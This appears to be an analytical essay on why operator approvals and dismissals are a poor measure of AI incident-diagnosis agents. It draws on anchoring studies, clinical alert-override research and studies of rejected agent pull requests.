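Anchoring is most harmful when a company reuses old verdicts to test a new agent. Suppose the company's engineers listed the causes of 1,000 past incidents by correcting the old agent's diagnoses. The old agent was right 800 times. The engineers caught 100 of its 200 mistakes, but investigated the other 100 and wrongly agreed with the agent. The list therefore has 100 errors, all of them the old agent's wrong diagnoses.

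The table shows how various new agents would score against this list if each did equally well on all incidents and never made the same mistake as the old agent.

| Agent | True accuracy | Score against the list |
|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 80% | 90% |
| New agent, equally good | 80% | 72% |
| New agent with half as many mistakes | 90% | 81% |
| Perfect agent | 100% | 90% |

Even a perfect agent could only tie with the old one. The shop would reject a replacement that makes half as many mistakes.

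The test favours a new agent that shares some of the old one's mistakes, because the list counts those mistakes as correct. Such an agent would do better than the table suggests. In Berzak and colleagues' results, each parser scored between 2 and 3 points higher on labels from its rival's output than on the human-made ones, probably in part because the two parsers made some of the same mistakes.

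Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this incorporation bias, which occurs when the test under study helps decide what counts as the truth. If doctors use a new blood test to decide who has a disease, the test will seem more accurate than it is. A set of test incidents can have the same flaw if an agent helped label them, as Datadog's agent did.

The shop could instead run both versions on live incidents and have operators judge each version's diagnoses. Neither version would have the advantage of having written the answers. But anchoring would still hide some of each version's mistakes and make the gap between the versions look smaller. A version that wrote more persuasive reports might also get more approvals without being right more often.

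### When following the agent makes sense

An operator can be right to move toward the agent's answer. If an engineer can't decide between two causes and the agent is usually right, its opinion is good evidence. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the pathologists' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 when they had the AI's estimate, even though it misled them in some cases.

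Beck and colleagues found a larger benefit. Students without suggestions matched the experts' labels on 71% of the tweets used for checking, compared with 91% for students who saw suggestions from a fixed model. That comparison overstates the benefit, because the model had learned from the same expert-labelled tweets and was right about 97% of them. But across all the tweets, the students rejected more than a quarter of its suggestions, and they didn't accept more over time. Beck and colleagues also cite several earlier studies that found no measurable bias when experts worked with suggested labels.

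Seeing the agent's answer can help the operator, but that doesn't make the operator's verdict a better grade. An engineer who adopts the agent's diagnosis when unsure may fix more outages, but the engineer's approval of that diagnosis then rests partly on the diagnosis itself. A company that wants its operators to use the agent's answer can still need someone who hasn't seen it to do the grading.

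There are good reasons to expect less anchoring in incident work than in these experiments. Many of the labelling tasks had no single right answer. When it is debatable whether a quote expresses mistrust, a suggestion can easily sway the label, and crowdworkers have little reason to dispute it. An outage, by contrast, has a factual cause that an engineer can sometimes test. For example, stopping the reporting job during the second outage would have shown whether the job was the cause, whatever the engineer had read beforehand.

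But the subjective tasks and the crowdworkers can't fully explain the anchoring. Berzak and colleagues' annotators had months of practice and written rules, and they still accepted mistakes that another student could recognise. A test of the cause can also mislead, as the shop's rollback did. Anchoring should be weakest when the operator runs a quick, decisive test and strongest when the operator has only a plausible explanation to rely on.

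### What is known about working engineers

There seems to be no published experiment in which on-call engineers diagnose the same incidents with and without an agent's answer. The existing evidence is thin. For example, *ARGUS* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing faults in Kubernetes (software that runs programs across many machines), reports interviews with six on-call engineers from one team, assessing a tool from their own organisation. The engineers verify each command before running it, which is reassuring about their actions but doesn't show what they would have concluded without the agent.

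Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 student and professional developers work for an hour each. Using a list of 15 kinds of bias, they classed 56% of the developers' actions involving an AI assistant as biased. But the developers chose their own projects and didn't repeat the work without the assistant, so the study can't show how much the assistant's answers changed the developers' own.

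The closest controlled evidence comes from code review, in which one developer looks for problems in another's program. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. The developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by ChatGPT in another third.

Developers who saw ChatGPT's review and developers who worked alone both found a median of 50% of the planted problems, even though ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of them on average. If the developers who saw a review had searched as well as those working alone and added their own finds to ChatGPT's, they would have found roughly 70%, assuming that the two overlapped only by chance, but they added very little. Their comments clustered on the lines that ChatGPT had flagged, covering a narrower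 range of lines and differing less from one another than the comments of developers working alone.

Choi and colleagues saw something similar at an earlier stage of their study, when the experts drew up the list of topics. The two experts who had GPT-4's list mostly merged or deleted its topics instead of adding their own. Five of the 20 topics on the final list were missing from GPT-4's version and came from the experts who worked without it.

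For an on-call engineer, this narrowing of attention may matter more than being persuaded by a bad argument. The shop's agent never mentioned the reporting job, so the engineer had no claim about it to dispute. ChatGPT has improved since Tufano and colleagues' experiment and would probably flag more of the planted problems now, but developers could still overlook any it missed.

### Asking for the operator's answer first

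Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the automated review only after they have submitted their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested a similar arrangement with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Some saw the AI's findings together with the image. The others recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

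The radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer overall. They also rarely changed their answers. This is a drawback because the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, although seeing its answer at the start improved their diagnoses only marginally. The order made little difference for findings that threatened the animal's life, so people may resist anchoring better when a mistake would be serious.

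The operator's first answer is valuable for grading an agent even if the operator never revises it, because the agent can't have influenced it. The shop could hide the agent's diagnosis until the engineer has typed a one-line guess or chosen "don't know". But engineers often guess wrong five minutes into an outage because they lack information, so a mismatch wouldn't show that the agent had erred. Engineers also shouldn't have to wait for help while customers can't pay.

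Operators may also dislike having to answer first. The radiologists who did so rated the AI as less useful. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI's code review at the start and another that they could question when they wished. They generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

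It is more practical to ask engineers to answer first on a random share of cases that can wait, such as failed builds. The shop could then compare how often engineers end up agreeing with the agent when they answered first and when they didn't. The difference would estimate anchoring among its own staff, which no outside experiment can measure.

### Showing alternatives

Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people might follow a model less closely if they saw alternatives or the model's confidence instead of a single set of suggestions, but they didn't test this. An agent could name two possible causes and the evidence for each, which would at least remind the engineer that the cause is uncertain. But if neither is the true cause, the engineer may still choose whichever seems more likely.

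Another option is to show the evidence before the conclusion. The practitioners in Jansson and colleagues' discussion found the root cause a useful starting point in meetings but preferred to start from the evidence when investigating failures in their test framework. An engineer who reads the logs first can form an opinion before seeing the agent's. But the agent still chooses which logs to show, and the shop's agent would have left out the ones about the reporting job.

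Alternatives are more clearly useful for comparing two versions of an agent. The shop can show a reviewer both versions' diagnoses unlabeled and in random order, much as Berzak and colleagues did with their fifth student, so that neither version has the advantage of being the one the reviewer corrects. The reviewer may still accept a mistake that both versions make, so the comparison is more reliable for telling which version is better than for measuring how good either one is.

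### Hiding the agent's answer from reviewers

The most direct remedy is to have someone establish the cause of the incident without seeing the agent's answer. They can do this afterward, when nobody is waiting, so the operator can use the agent freely during the incident.

Other records can reveal the agent's answer even after its report is deleted. The ticket for the shop's first outage would show that the engineer rolled back the 2:20 deployment at about 3:00, which gives away the agent's diagnosis. Colleagues may have repeated the diagnosis in chat, and the write-up may have copied the agent's wording. A blind reviewer should start from the original logs and measurements and a bare timeline of events. The rollback has to stay on that timeline because it affected the system, but the reviewer doesn't need to know who or what proposed it.

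The reviewer writes down a cause, and a second person then decides whether it matches the agent's. Anchoring can return at this step. If the reviewer writes "orders table locked" and the agent blamed "database settings", a lenient matcher might count them as a match because both are database problems. The shop should decide beforehand how specific a match must be. The matcher shouldn't know which version of the agent wrote the diagnosis.

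Blind review also loses any time the agent's answer would have saved. The experts in Choi and colleagues' study needed more than twice as long without suggestions. But the crowdworkers and the code reviewers were no slower without them, because taking a suggestion seriously means reading and checking it. For an outage that takes hours to explain, starting from the agent's answer could save a reviewer a lot of time if it is right, but may make the review longer if it is wrong.

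## What clinical override records show about dismissals

Operators also dismiss suggestions for reasons unrelated to whether the suggestions were right. Much of the evidence comes from hospitals, where prescribing software warns doctors about risky drug orders and records their responses. For more than twenty years, researchers have reviewed patients' charts to judge whether doctors were right to ignore the warnings.

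### When a dismissal carries no information

Dismissal is outcome-independent when operators dismiss correct and wrong suggestions at the same rate:

P(V=0 | Y=1, R=1) = P(V=0 | Y=0, R=1)

If operators dismiss 40% of correct suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, the dashboard shows a 60% approval rate whether the agent is right 10% of the time or 95%.

A single dismissal is no more useful than the total. Among suggestions with a verdict, Bayes' rule gives:

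odds that a dismissed suggestion is wrong = odds that any suggestion is wrong × P(dismiss | wrong) / P(dismiss | correct)

Suppose the shop's agent is right 80% of the time, so the odds that a suggestion is wrong are 1 to 4. If operators dismiss 40% of wrong suggestions and 40% of correct ones, the odds for a dismissed suggestion are still 1 to 4, and checking dismissals finds the agent's mistakes no better than picking suggestions at random. If operators instead dismiss 60% of the wrong suggestions and 20% of the correct ones, the odds rise to 3 to 4. Dismissals are then a useful place to look for errors, but more than half of the dismissed suggestions are still correct.

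The two rates needn't be equal to cause trouble. If d1 is the dismissal rate for correct suggestions, d0 the rate for wrong ones and p the agent's accuracy, then:

approval rate = 1 − d0 + (d0 − d1) × p

Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the approval rate by only d0 − d1 points, where d0 is the fraction of wrong suggestions that operators dismiss and d1 is the fraction of correct ones. If operators dismiss 45% of wrong suggestions and 35% of correct ones, improving accuracy from 80% to 90% raises the approval rate from 63% to 64%.

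EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* reports that users of a newly installed hospital records system overrode every one of its warnings about drugs and kidney disease. Because users overrode all of them, no one could use the overrides to tell good warnings from bad ones.

### Medication alerts and the override screen

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes a typical alert system used by 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software checked it against the patient's other medicines using about 5,000 rules. If the combination could be life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. If it was likely to cause serious injury, a window opened with a recommendation, and the doctor could cancel the order or override the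 alert, which required picking a reason such as "Will monitor as recommended". For less serious combinations, the software showed a notice that didn't interrupt the order.

An override corresponds to a dismissal, and cancelling the order corresponds to an approval. Doctors override most alerts. In the 23 studies that Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that staff overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023.

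Many alerts are useless, so such override rates don't prove that doctors are careless. In one group of intensive care units, for example, the software often warned about combining two blood thinners when the doctor was switching from one to the other.

### What chart reviewers found

To judge an override, reviewers read the patient's chart and apply criteria for that type of alert. For example, they may accept an override of an allergy warning if the patient has since taken the drug without a reaction. In Poly and colleagues' review, the share of overrides that reviewers considered appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. The table shows three of those studies and a later one about high-priority drug interactions.

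| Setting | Alerts overridden | Appropriate overrides | Lowest and highest, by type of alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient care | 53% of 157,483 | 53% of a sample of 600 | 12% (kidney function), 92% (allergy) |
| A 793-bed teaching hospital | 73% for three main types | about 60% | 2% (kidney function), 98% (duplicate drugs) |
| Six intensive care units | 88.5% | 82% | 14% (older patients), 87.5% (kidney function) |
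| High-priority interactions at an academic health centre | 96% | 45% | 0.5% (most severe), 69% (others) |

Outpatient doctors were usually wrong to override warnings about a patient's kidneys, while doctors in intensive care were usually right. The difference probably comes more from the alerts than from the doctors. About half of the kidney overrides in intensive care concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered those alerts clinically insignificant. A hospital can therefore change its share of appropriate overrides by switching a few alert rules on or off.

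The reviewers' judgements seem to track patient harm. In the intensive care study, reviewers looked for adverse drug events (injuries from using a drug) without knowing whether the override had been judged appropriate. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The drug was only a possible cause in 52 of the 56 cases of harm, but that uncertainty affects both groups. At the academic health centre, among patients who received the drug, harm followed 9.4% of inappropriate overrides and 4.3% of appropriate ones.

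### Why reviewing overrides isn't enough

These percentages don't show whether doctors override wrong alerts more often than right ones. Reviewing only the overrides shows what share of the dismissed alerts were wrong, but finding what share of the wrong alerts doctors dismissed also requires reviewing the alerts they accepted. McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) point out in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies haven't done this.

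The outpatient figures show how much this matters. Of every 1,000 alerts, doctors overrode 526. If the sample is typical, about 279 of those overrides were appropriate and 247 were not. Suppose that an appropriate override means the alert was wrong for that patient. The two dismissal rates then depend on the 474 accepted alerts, which the reviewers didn't examine:

| Share of accepted alerts that were right | Override rate for right alerts | Override rate for wrong alerts |
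|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 100% |
| 47% | 53% | 53% |
| 0% | 100% | 37% |

All three rows fit the published figures. In the first, doctors dismiss every wrong alert but also a third of the right ones. In the second, their decisions are no better than chance, and in the third they are worse than chance.

The uncertainty shrinks when prescribers override nearly everything, because few accepted alerts are left. At the academic health centre, prescribers overrode 15,318 of 16,011 alerts. The reviewers' sample implies that roughly 4,900 of the overridden alerts were right and 10,400 were wrong. If all 693 accepted alerts were right, prescribers overrode 88% of the right alerts and 100% of the wrong ones. If all 693 were wrong, they overrode 100% of the right alerts and 94% of the wrong ones. The rates differ by at most about 12 points in either case, so an override there was very weak evidence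 that the alert was wrong, though the rare acceptances may have been more informative.

These calculations also simplify what counts as an appropriate override. An alert can correctly warn that two drugs interact, and the doctor can still be right to prescribe both and order blood tests. *A framework for evaluating the appropriateness of clinical decision support alerts* (McCoy, Waitman and colleagues, 2012) therefore assesses the alert and the response separately.

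Researchers can confuse the share of overrides that were appropriate with the share of alerts that were appropriate. Poly and colleagues list 63.5% as the share of appropriate overrides for the 2003 study *Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care*. But the reviewers in that study judged 36.5% of the alerts inappropriate, so 63.5% appears to be the share of alerts that were sound, and overriding a sound alert would often be a mistake. Unusually, the 2003 study examined 67 alerts that doctors had heeded as well as 122 that they had overridden. It found three adverse drug events after overrides and none after heeded alerts, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

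### Studies that looked at both responses

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support System* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022), a study at a hospital in Seoul, comes closest to a direct test. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed 382 alerts from the emergency department, 200 of which the computer had logged as overridden and 182 as accepted. The reviewers considered 7% of the overridden alerts relevant to the patient, and 7.7% of the accepted ones.

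By that measure, the log contained no sign of which alerts were relevant. But each group had only 14 relevant alerts, too few to rule out a twofold difference in the odds.

The reviewers got a different result when they looked at what doctors finally ordered. Many doctors had deleted an order after an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override. By this definition, doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts (54%) and 340 of the 354 irrelevant ones (96%). Their final decisions therefore depended on whether the alert was relevant, though their first recorded responses apparently didn't.

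Both results warrant caution. The alerts were lines of text that required no response, and the researchers chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode. The reviewers agreed only moderately on the alerts and less on the responses. They also judged both, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

Pharmacy Times' *Prescriber Response to Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in High-Risk Patients* (2013) describes a randomised trial with 1,029 physicians that used blood tests instead of reviewers' opinions to identify high-risk patients. The alerts warned about drug combinations that can raise potassium to dangerous levels, and some of the physicians saw the patient's latest potassium and kidney results inside the alert. If physicians had been selective, they would have heeded more alerts about patients whose results already put them at high risk.

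Physicians who saw the results heeded alerts about high-risk patients about as often as alerts about other patients (15.3% and 14.6%). Physicians who saw the ordinary alert heeded 16.8% of alerts about high-risk patients and 18.6% of the others. The researchers also found evidence that the risk was real. Of the ten patients with the highest potassium levels who had received the drugs anyway, four had developed an excess of potassium, compared with none of the ten patients with the lowest levels. The trial didn't measure whether physicians took other precautions, such as extra blood tests, so some may have responded to the risk without cancelling the order.

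Dismissals can also be very informative. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, pharmacists checked prescriptions with a language model that warned them about 77 possible problems. They accepted 66 of the warnings, 5 of them wrongly, and overrode the other 11, all but one of them rightly. They therefore dismissed 10 of the 15 wrong warnings (67%) but only 1 of the 62 right ones (2%). They accepted 86% of all the warnings, and 81% of all the warnings were right.

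Two pharmacists and 77 warnings are too few to establish a general rate. The pharmacists may have done so well because checking prescriptions was their task rather than an interruption to it, and because most of the warnings were worth reading.

### What the recorded reasons add

A company could ask operators why they dismissed a suggestion, to try to separate the informative dismissals from the rest. Hospitals have asked prescribers the same question about drug-interaction alerts. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 3.1 million of these alerts from ten American sites. Prescribers overrode 91% of them and gave a coded reason for about 2 million of the overrides.

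Together, the sites offered 177 different override reasons, and one site had a list of 100. Half of the reasons (89), such as "Patient is NOT pregnant", had nothing to do with drug interactions. Many sites used the same list for every kind of medication alert. Prescribers chose irrelevant reasons about 85,000 times, which convinced Wright and colleagues that some prescribers weren't choosing accurately. They suspect many pick the first item or a random one to get past the screen. In earlier studies of systems that required a typed explanation, users often entered a space or random characters.

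Taken at face value, most of the reasons don't dispute the alert. "Will monitor or take precautions" accounts for 40% of the overrides with a reason, "benefit outweighs risk" for 18% and an adjusted dose for 5%. All three accept that the drugs may interact. Only about a fifth of the reasons fall into the category for alerts that were inaccurate or not clinically significant. One site supplied two-thirds of the data, so the percentages mostly reflect its prescribers, but they show that it would be wrong to count every override as a report of an error.

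Some prescribers agreed with the alert while overriding it. In about 12,000 overrides, the prescriber gave a reason such as "Order this agent, will stop other drug". An operator who dismisses an AI agent's report because they are about to apply the fix it recommends by hand would leave a similar record.

A doctor's promise to act later is hard to trust. Slight and colleagues examined 121 appropriate overrides in which the doctor had promised to monitor the patient. The doctor ordered the monitoring test in time in only 43 (36%). They sampled the 62 doctors with the highest override rates, so other doctors may do better. Most overrides in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, also came with a promise to act later, such as by repeating the measurement or reviewing the chart (661 of 742).

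The override reason closest to "the agent was wrong" is "Inaccurate warning". *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) examined its use in intensive care. Only 22 of the 493 staff who overrode alerts ever chose it, and it accounted for 1% of overrides. Reviewers agreed with 61 (66%) of the 93 such overrides they examined, including 40 of the 48 for allergy alerts but none of the 15 for drug interaction alerts.

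The zero partly reflects a strict standard. Reviewers counted an interaction alert as accurate if the interaction carried any risk of harm, however rare. A doctor who was already monitoring the patient's heart rhythm may have considered the same alert wrong. Even so, a doctor's explicit claim that an alert was inaccurate did not guarantee that it was. Operators' clicks on a "wrong diagnosis" button for an AI agent would need to be checked in the same way.

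### Alert fatigue

The usual explanation for high override rates is alert fatigue, in which people who receive too many unhelpful alerts start ignoring all of them. Fatigue would make dismissals independent of outcomes, because a doctor who no longer reads alerts can't tell the good ones from the bad.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance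 of newly introduced reminders didn't decline steadily over time.

In *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era*, Bryant, Fletcher and Payne (2014) studied 461 hospital physicians over four days and found no significant correlation between the number of drug alerts a physician received and the share the physician overrode. They concluded that fatigue didn't seem to contribute to the overrides.

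The two results can be reconciled. The hospital physicians saw an average of only 1.3 alerts a day and overrode 93% of them, so the busiest had little room to override more. Four days is also too short to show a habit that formed over years. Ancker and colleagues' drug alerts also left little room for overrides to increase, since clinicians accepted less than 1% of them. Their clear results come from the reminders, which clinicians accepted about a fifth of the time.

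But a fall in acceptance doesn't prove fatigue, because a third reminder about the same vaccination is probably less useful than the first, and a careful clinician would ignore it more often. Ancker and colleagues used repetition as a proxy for uninformative alerts because they couldn't review more than a million alerts by hand. To show that fatigue makes override records unreliable, researchers need to find that clinicians who get more alerts also ignore more of the alerts they should have followed. Ancker and colleagues cite one study that comes close, in which inappropriate overrides were associated with the number of less important alerts that arrived at the same time.

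### Other influences on overrides

Some people override alerts more often than others. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* compares the 25 doctors who most often overrode kidney alerts with the rest. The first group overrode 95% and the second 79%. A slightly smaller share of the first group's overrides were appropriate, whereas the share should have been larger if those doctors had merely received more useless alerts.

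Whether clinicians override an alert can depend more on the patient's history than on the risk the alert describes. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes make them slower to break down certain painkillers. Clinicians overrode 30% of the alerts for the slowest group, who face the higher risk, and 39% for the intermediate group. But they overrode 60% of alerts when the patient had taken such painkillers before and only 4% when the patient hadn't.

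Overriding an alert about a drug the patient has already tolerated may be sensible, since that patient is less likely to react badly to it, although past tolerance doesn't guarantee safety. The override may also reflect reluctance to reopen an old decision. A company faces the same ambiguity when operators dismiss an agent's diagnoses of recurring faults.

The form and timing of an alert also affect whether clinicians dismiss it. According to *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders stopped 1%. The hospital chose the stronger forms partly because the problems were more serious, but doctors also ignored some kinds of problem more often because the hospital had downgraded them to reminders. In interviews for *Experiences of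 Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, participants said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a chart for some other purpose, so a dismissed alert may still be correct.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A medication alert arrives after the doctor has decided what to prescribe, so accepting it means giving up a plan. An incident agent often reports before the engineer has any plan, so following its suggestion may be easier than rejecting it. The same reluctance to change one's mind that makes doctors override correct alerts could make engineers approve wrong diagnoses. Clinical override rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often engineers dismiss correct suggestions.

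Interruptive alerts also force a response. A doctor who has no time for an alert must still click something, and the log records an override. Busy engineers can ignore an agent's report, which leaves a missing verdict instead of a dismissal. Their recorded dismissals may therefore be more deliberate and more informative than doctors' overrides. That advantage disappears if the company requires engineers to give a verdict before closing a ticket.

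The quality of the suggestions differs as well. Most of the alerts in Seoul were irrelevant, so a manager who assumed that every overridden alert was irrelevant would usually have been right. The same assumption is much less safe with a good agent. If an agent is right 80% of the time and operators dismiss 10% of its correct suggestions and 30% of its wrong ones, they dismiss 8 correct suggestions and 6 wrong ones out of every 100. These operators are three times as likely to dismiss a wrong suggestion as a correct one, yet most of their dismissals are mistaken. That majority grows as the agent improves, unless operators also become less likely to dismiss correct suggestions.

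Operator fatigue should depend on how often the agent sends messages. In Ancker and colleagues' study, the typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and almost 1,000 drug alerts a year. An agent that reports only serious outages won't come near that number, but one that reports every failed build or security alert might.

It should be easier to establish whether an agent's diagnosis of an outage was right than whether a clinical alert was. An alert warns of a risk, which may have been real even if the patient comes to no harm, so reviewers have to rely on criteria about which experts can disagree. An outage has already happened and has a cause against which reviewers can check the diagnosis. A company that reviews a sample of both approved and dismissed diagnoses can therefore measure the two dismissal rates directly, using a firmer standard than most of the hospital researchers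 had.

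## What dismissals mean in engineering and security work

Software engineers also reject correct suggestions, usually without the written reasons that hospitals collect. Alba reports that over 60 days, customers of Mendral, the company whose agent diagnoses failed builds, merged 68.3% of the 628 proposed fixes they decided on. A team can reject a fix and still agree with the diagnosis behind it, so the rest were not necessarily the agent's mistakes.

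### Three correct diagnoses that a team rejected

The three rejected fixes that Alba's team examined show how this happens. All three came from the customer that merged only 1 of 14. In one case, 19 test files were failing because the testing tool wasn't set up to imitate a web browser. The agent proposed adding the missing setting to an existing configuration file. The customer rejected the change, then put the same setting in a new file.

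In another case, a test file tried to load code from the wrong place. The agent proposed correcting the path, but the customer deleted the test. In the last case, a list of software versions went out of date when bots changed the code. The agent proposed updating the list automatically, but the customer chose not to put work into that, and the same failure keeps coming back.

Build failures often have several reasonable fixes. Alba has seen teams deal with a test that fails at random by retrying it, adding a pause, correcting the timing fault in the code, isolating the test from others or deleting it. The merge rate therefore depends partly on whether the agent picks the fix the team would have picked. It can also overstate the agent's success, because Mendral counts a test as resolved whether the fix removes the underlying fault or only retries the test until it passes.

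### Dismissals and stated confidence

Mendral's agent gives each finding a confidence score. The score rises when several log entries support the diagnosis, when a code change lines up with the failure, and when the agent has validated a fix. Alba compares the scores with what teams did:

| Stated confidence | Findings | Resolved | Dismissed | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 353 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
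| 70 | 712 | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| 80 | 1,554 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| 90 | 6,230 | 41% | 42% | 17% |
| 100 | 36 | 83% | 6% | 11% |

Teams dismissed 42% of findings with a confidence score of 90 and 21% of those with a score of 70. Alba infers that findings with higher scores are wrong more often, where "wrong" means that a team dismissed the finding as invalid.

The table's 3,216 dismissals include every kind of dismissal, so the total doesn't show how often there was no real problem. Teams marked only 81 of Mendral's 9,226 incidents as "invalid", the label for that case. Other dismissals carry labels such as "duplicate" or "wont_fix", and some may mean that nobody had time.

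Alba doesn't say how the 81 invalid marks were spread across the confidence scores. If all of them were at 90, they would make up 1.3% of the findings at that score, and teams would have dismissed about 40% for other reasons. If all of them were at 70, they would make up 11% of the findings at that score, and the agent would look much less reliable at 70 than at 90. The published figures fit both possibilities, and they don't rule out Alba's conclusion, since Alba suspects that many of the duplicates and "wont_fix" cases were also wrong.

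The dismissal rate stays between 21% and 25% up to a confidence score of 80, then jumps at 90, which is also where Mendral's agent starts opening fixes on its own by default. A team that receives an unrequested fix may reject it and dismiss the finding too, which could raise the dismissal rate even if the diagnoses were equally good. But the agent can also open fixes at 100, where teams dismissed only 2 of the 36 findings, so the threshold can't be the whole explanation.

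The distinction matters because Mendral plans to calibrate the scores against how often teams resolved earlier findings. On these figures, a score of 90 would become 41% and a score of 70 would become 52%. If most dismissals at 90 were duplicates or unwanted fixes, the calibrated scores would lead engineers to distrust the diagnoses with the most evidence behind them.

### Why the invalid marks aren't a clean minimum

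Alba calls the 81 invalid marks, 0.88% of incidents, a "floor" on the share of findings that were demonstrably wrong. That is true only if the agent was wrong in all 81 cases, but engineers can be mistaken too. When reviewers checked the "inaccurate warning" overrides in intensive care, they agreed with only 66%. The same share here would leave about 53 real errors, or 0.6% of incidents. Nobody knows whether engineers' marks are more reliable than hospital staff's overrides, but the hospital figure shows why the marks need to be checked.

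The invalid label also depends more on the problem than on the diagnosis. An engineer who expects tests to fail in unfinished work may mark the finding invalid, even if the agent explained the failure correctly. Conversely, the agent may blame the wrong cause for a real problem, as it did when it attributed the failing builds to import errors that turned out to be harmless. An engineer who knows that the builds are failing has no reason to say that the problem isn't real.

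There were probably many more than 81 errors, because engineers miss some mistakes and notice others without marking them. But the 81 marks alone can't establish a minimum.

### Why developers reject agents' code

Researchers have studied why pull requests, which are proposed code changes that other developers review before merging, are rejected. The four studies below all use AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests from 2025.

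*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) inspected 353 rejections and found clear signs of failure by the agent, such as failed tests, in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were related to how the project was run. For example, somebody had already submitted the same change, or the pull request was only a test. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) found that duplicates made up 23% of a sample of 600 pull requests. Only 3% of the sample was rejected mainly because the code did the wrong thing, though another 17% failed automatic builds or tests.

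Many of the rejections came with no explanation. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked only at rejected bug fixes and couldn't find a clear reason for about half of the rejections. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, found no stated reason for 69% of the agents' rejected pull requests.

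| Study | Rejections sampled | Visible fault in the code | No visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | 33% |
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 38% (no real human review) |
| Abujadallah and colleagues | 306 | 13% | 49% |
| Nakashima and colleagues | 545 by agents | about 1% | 69% |

The studies define faults differently, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Peralta and colleagues also tried to exclude pull requests that no person had reviewed, which probably removed many rejections that had no explanation. Unexplained rejections also make the share of faulty fixes uncertain within a single study. In Abujadallah and colleagues' sample, 13% of the rejected fixes were visibly faulty, but the share would be 63% if all the unexplained ones were faulty too.

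Nakashima and colleagues also examined 109 rejected pull requests that weren't labelled as coming from agents and found that 62% had no stated reason, so unexplained rejections aren't limited to agents' work. Developers seldom say they rejected code because an AI wrote it. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports explicit distrust in 1.8% of rejections, although some of the unexplained ones may have had the same cause.

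Some pull requests close without anyone deciding to reject them. Nakashima and colleagues attributed 32% of rejections for one agent, Devin, to inactivity, and Devin can close its own pull requests after a week without a response. A dashboard that counts every closed pull request as a dismissal would count these automatic closures as operator verdicts.

Reasons for rejection also vary between agents, which makes rejection rates a poor way to compare them. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, 48% of the rejected pull requests from OpenAI's Codex had a visible fault, compared with 24% of Devin's. Counting each rejection as one error would therefore overstate Devin's errors more than Codex's. Merged pull requests weren't always accepted as first submitted, either. In 15% of those that Peralta and colleagues inspected, a reviewer had asked for changes or made some themselves.

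In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), developers accepted an agent's feedback on their code in 114 discussions and said it was factually wrong or a false alarm in 63. In another 112, they explained that they had written the code that way on purpose. In those cases, the agent may have described the code accurately but been wrong to call it a fault. Whether its comment counts as correct depends on whether the standard requires the agent to know what the developer intended.

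Agents write better code now than they did in 2025, so visible faults probably account for a smaller share of today's rejections. Teams can still reject good code because someone else has fixed the same bug or because they don't need the change.

### The third grade in security work

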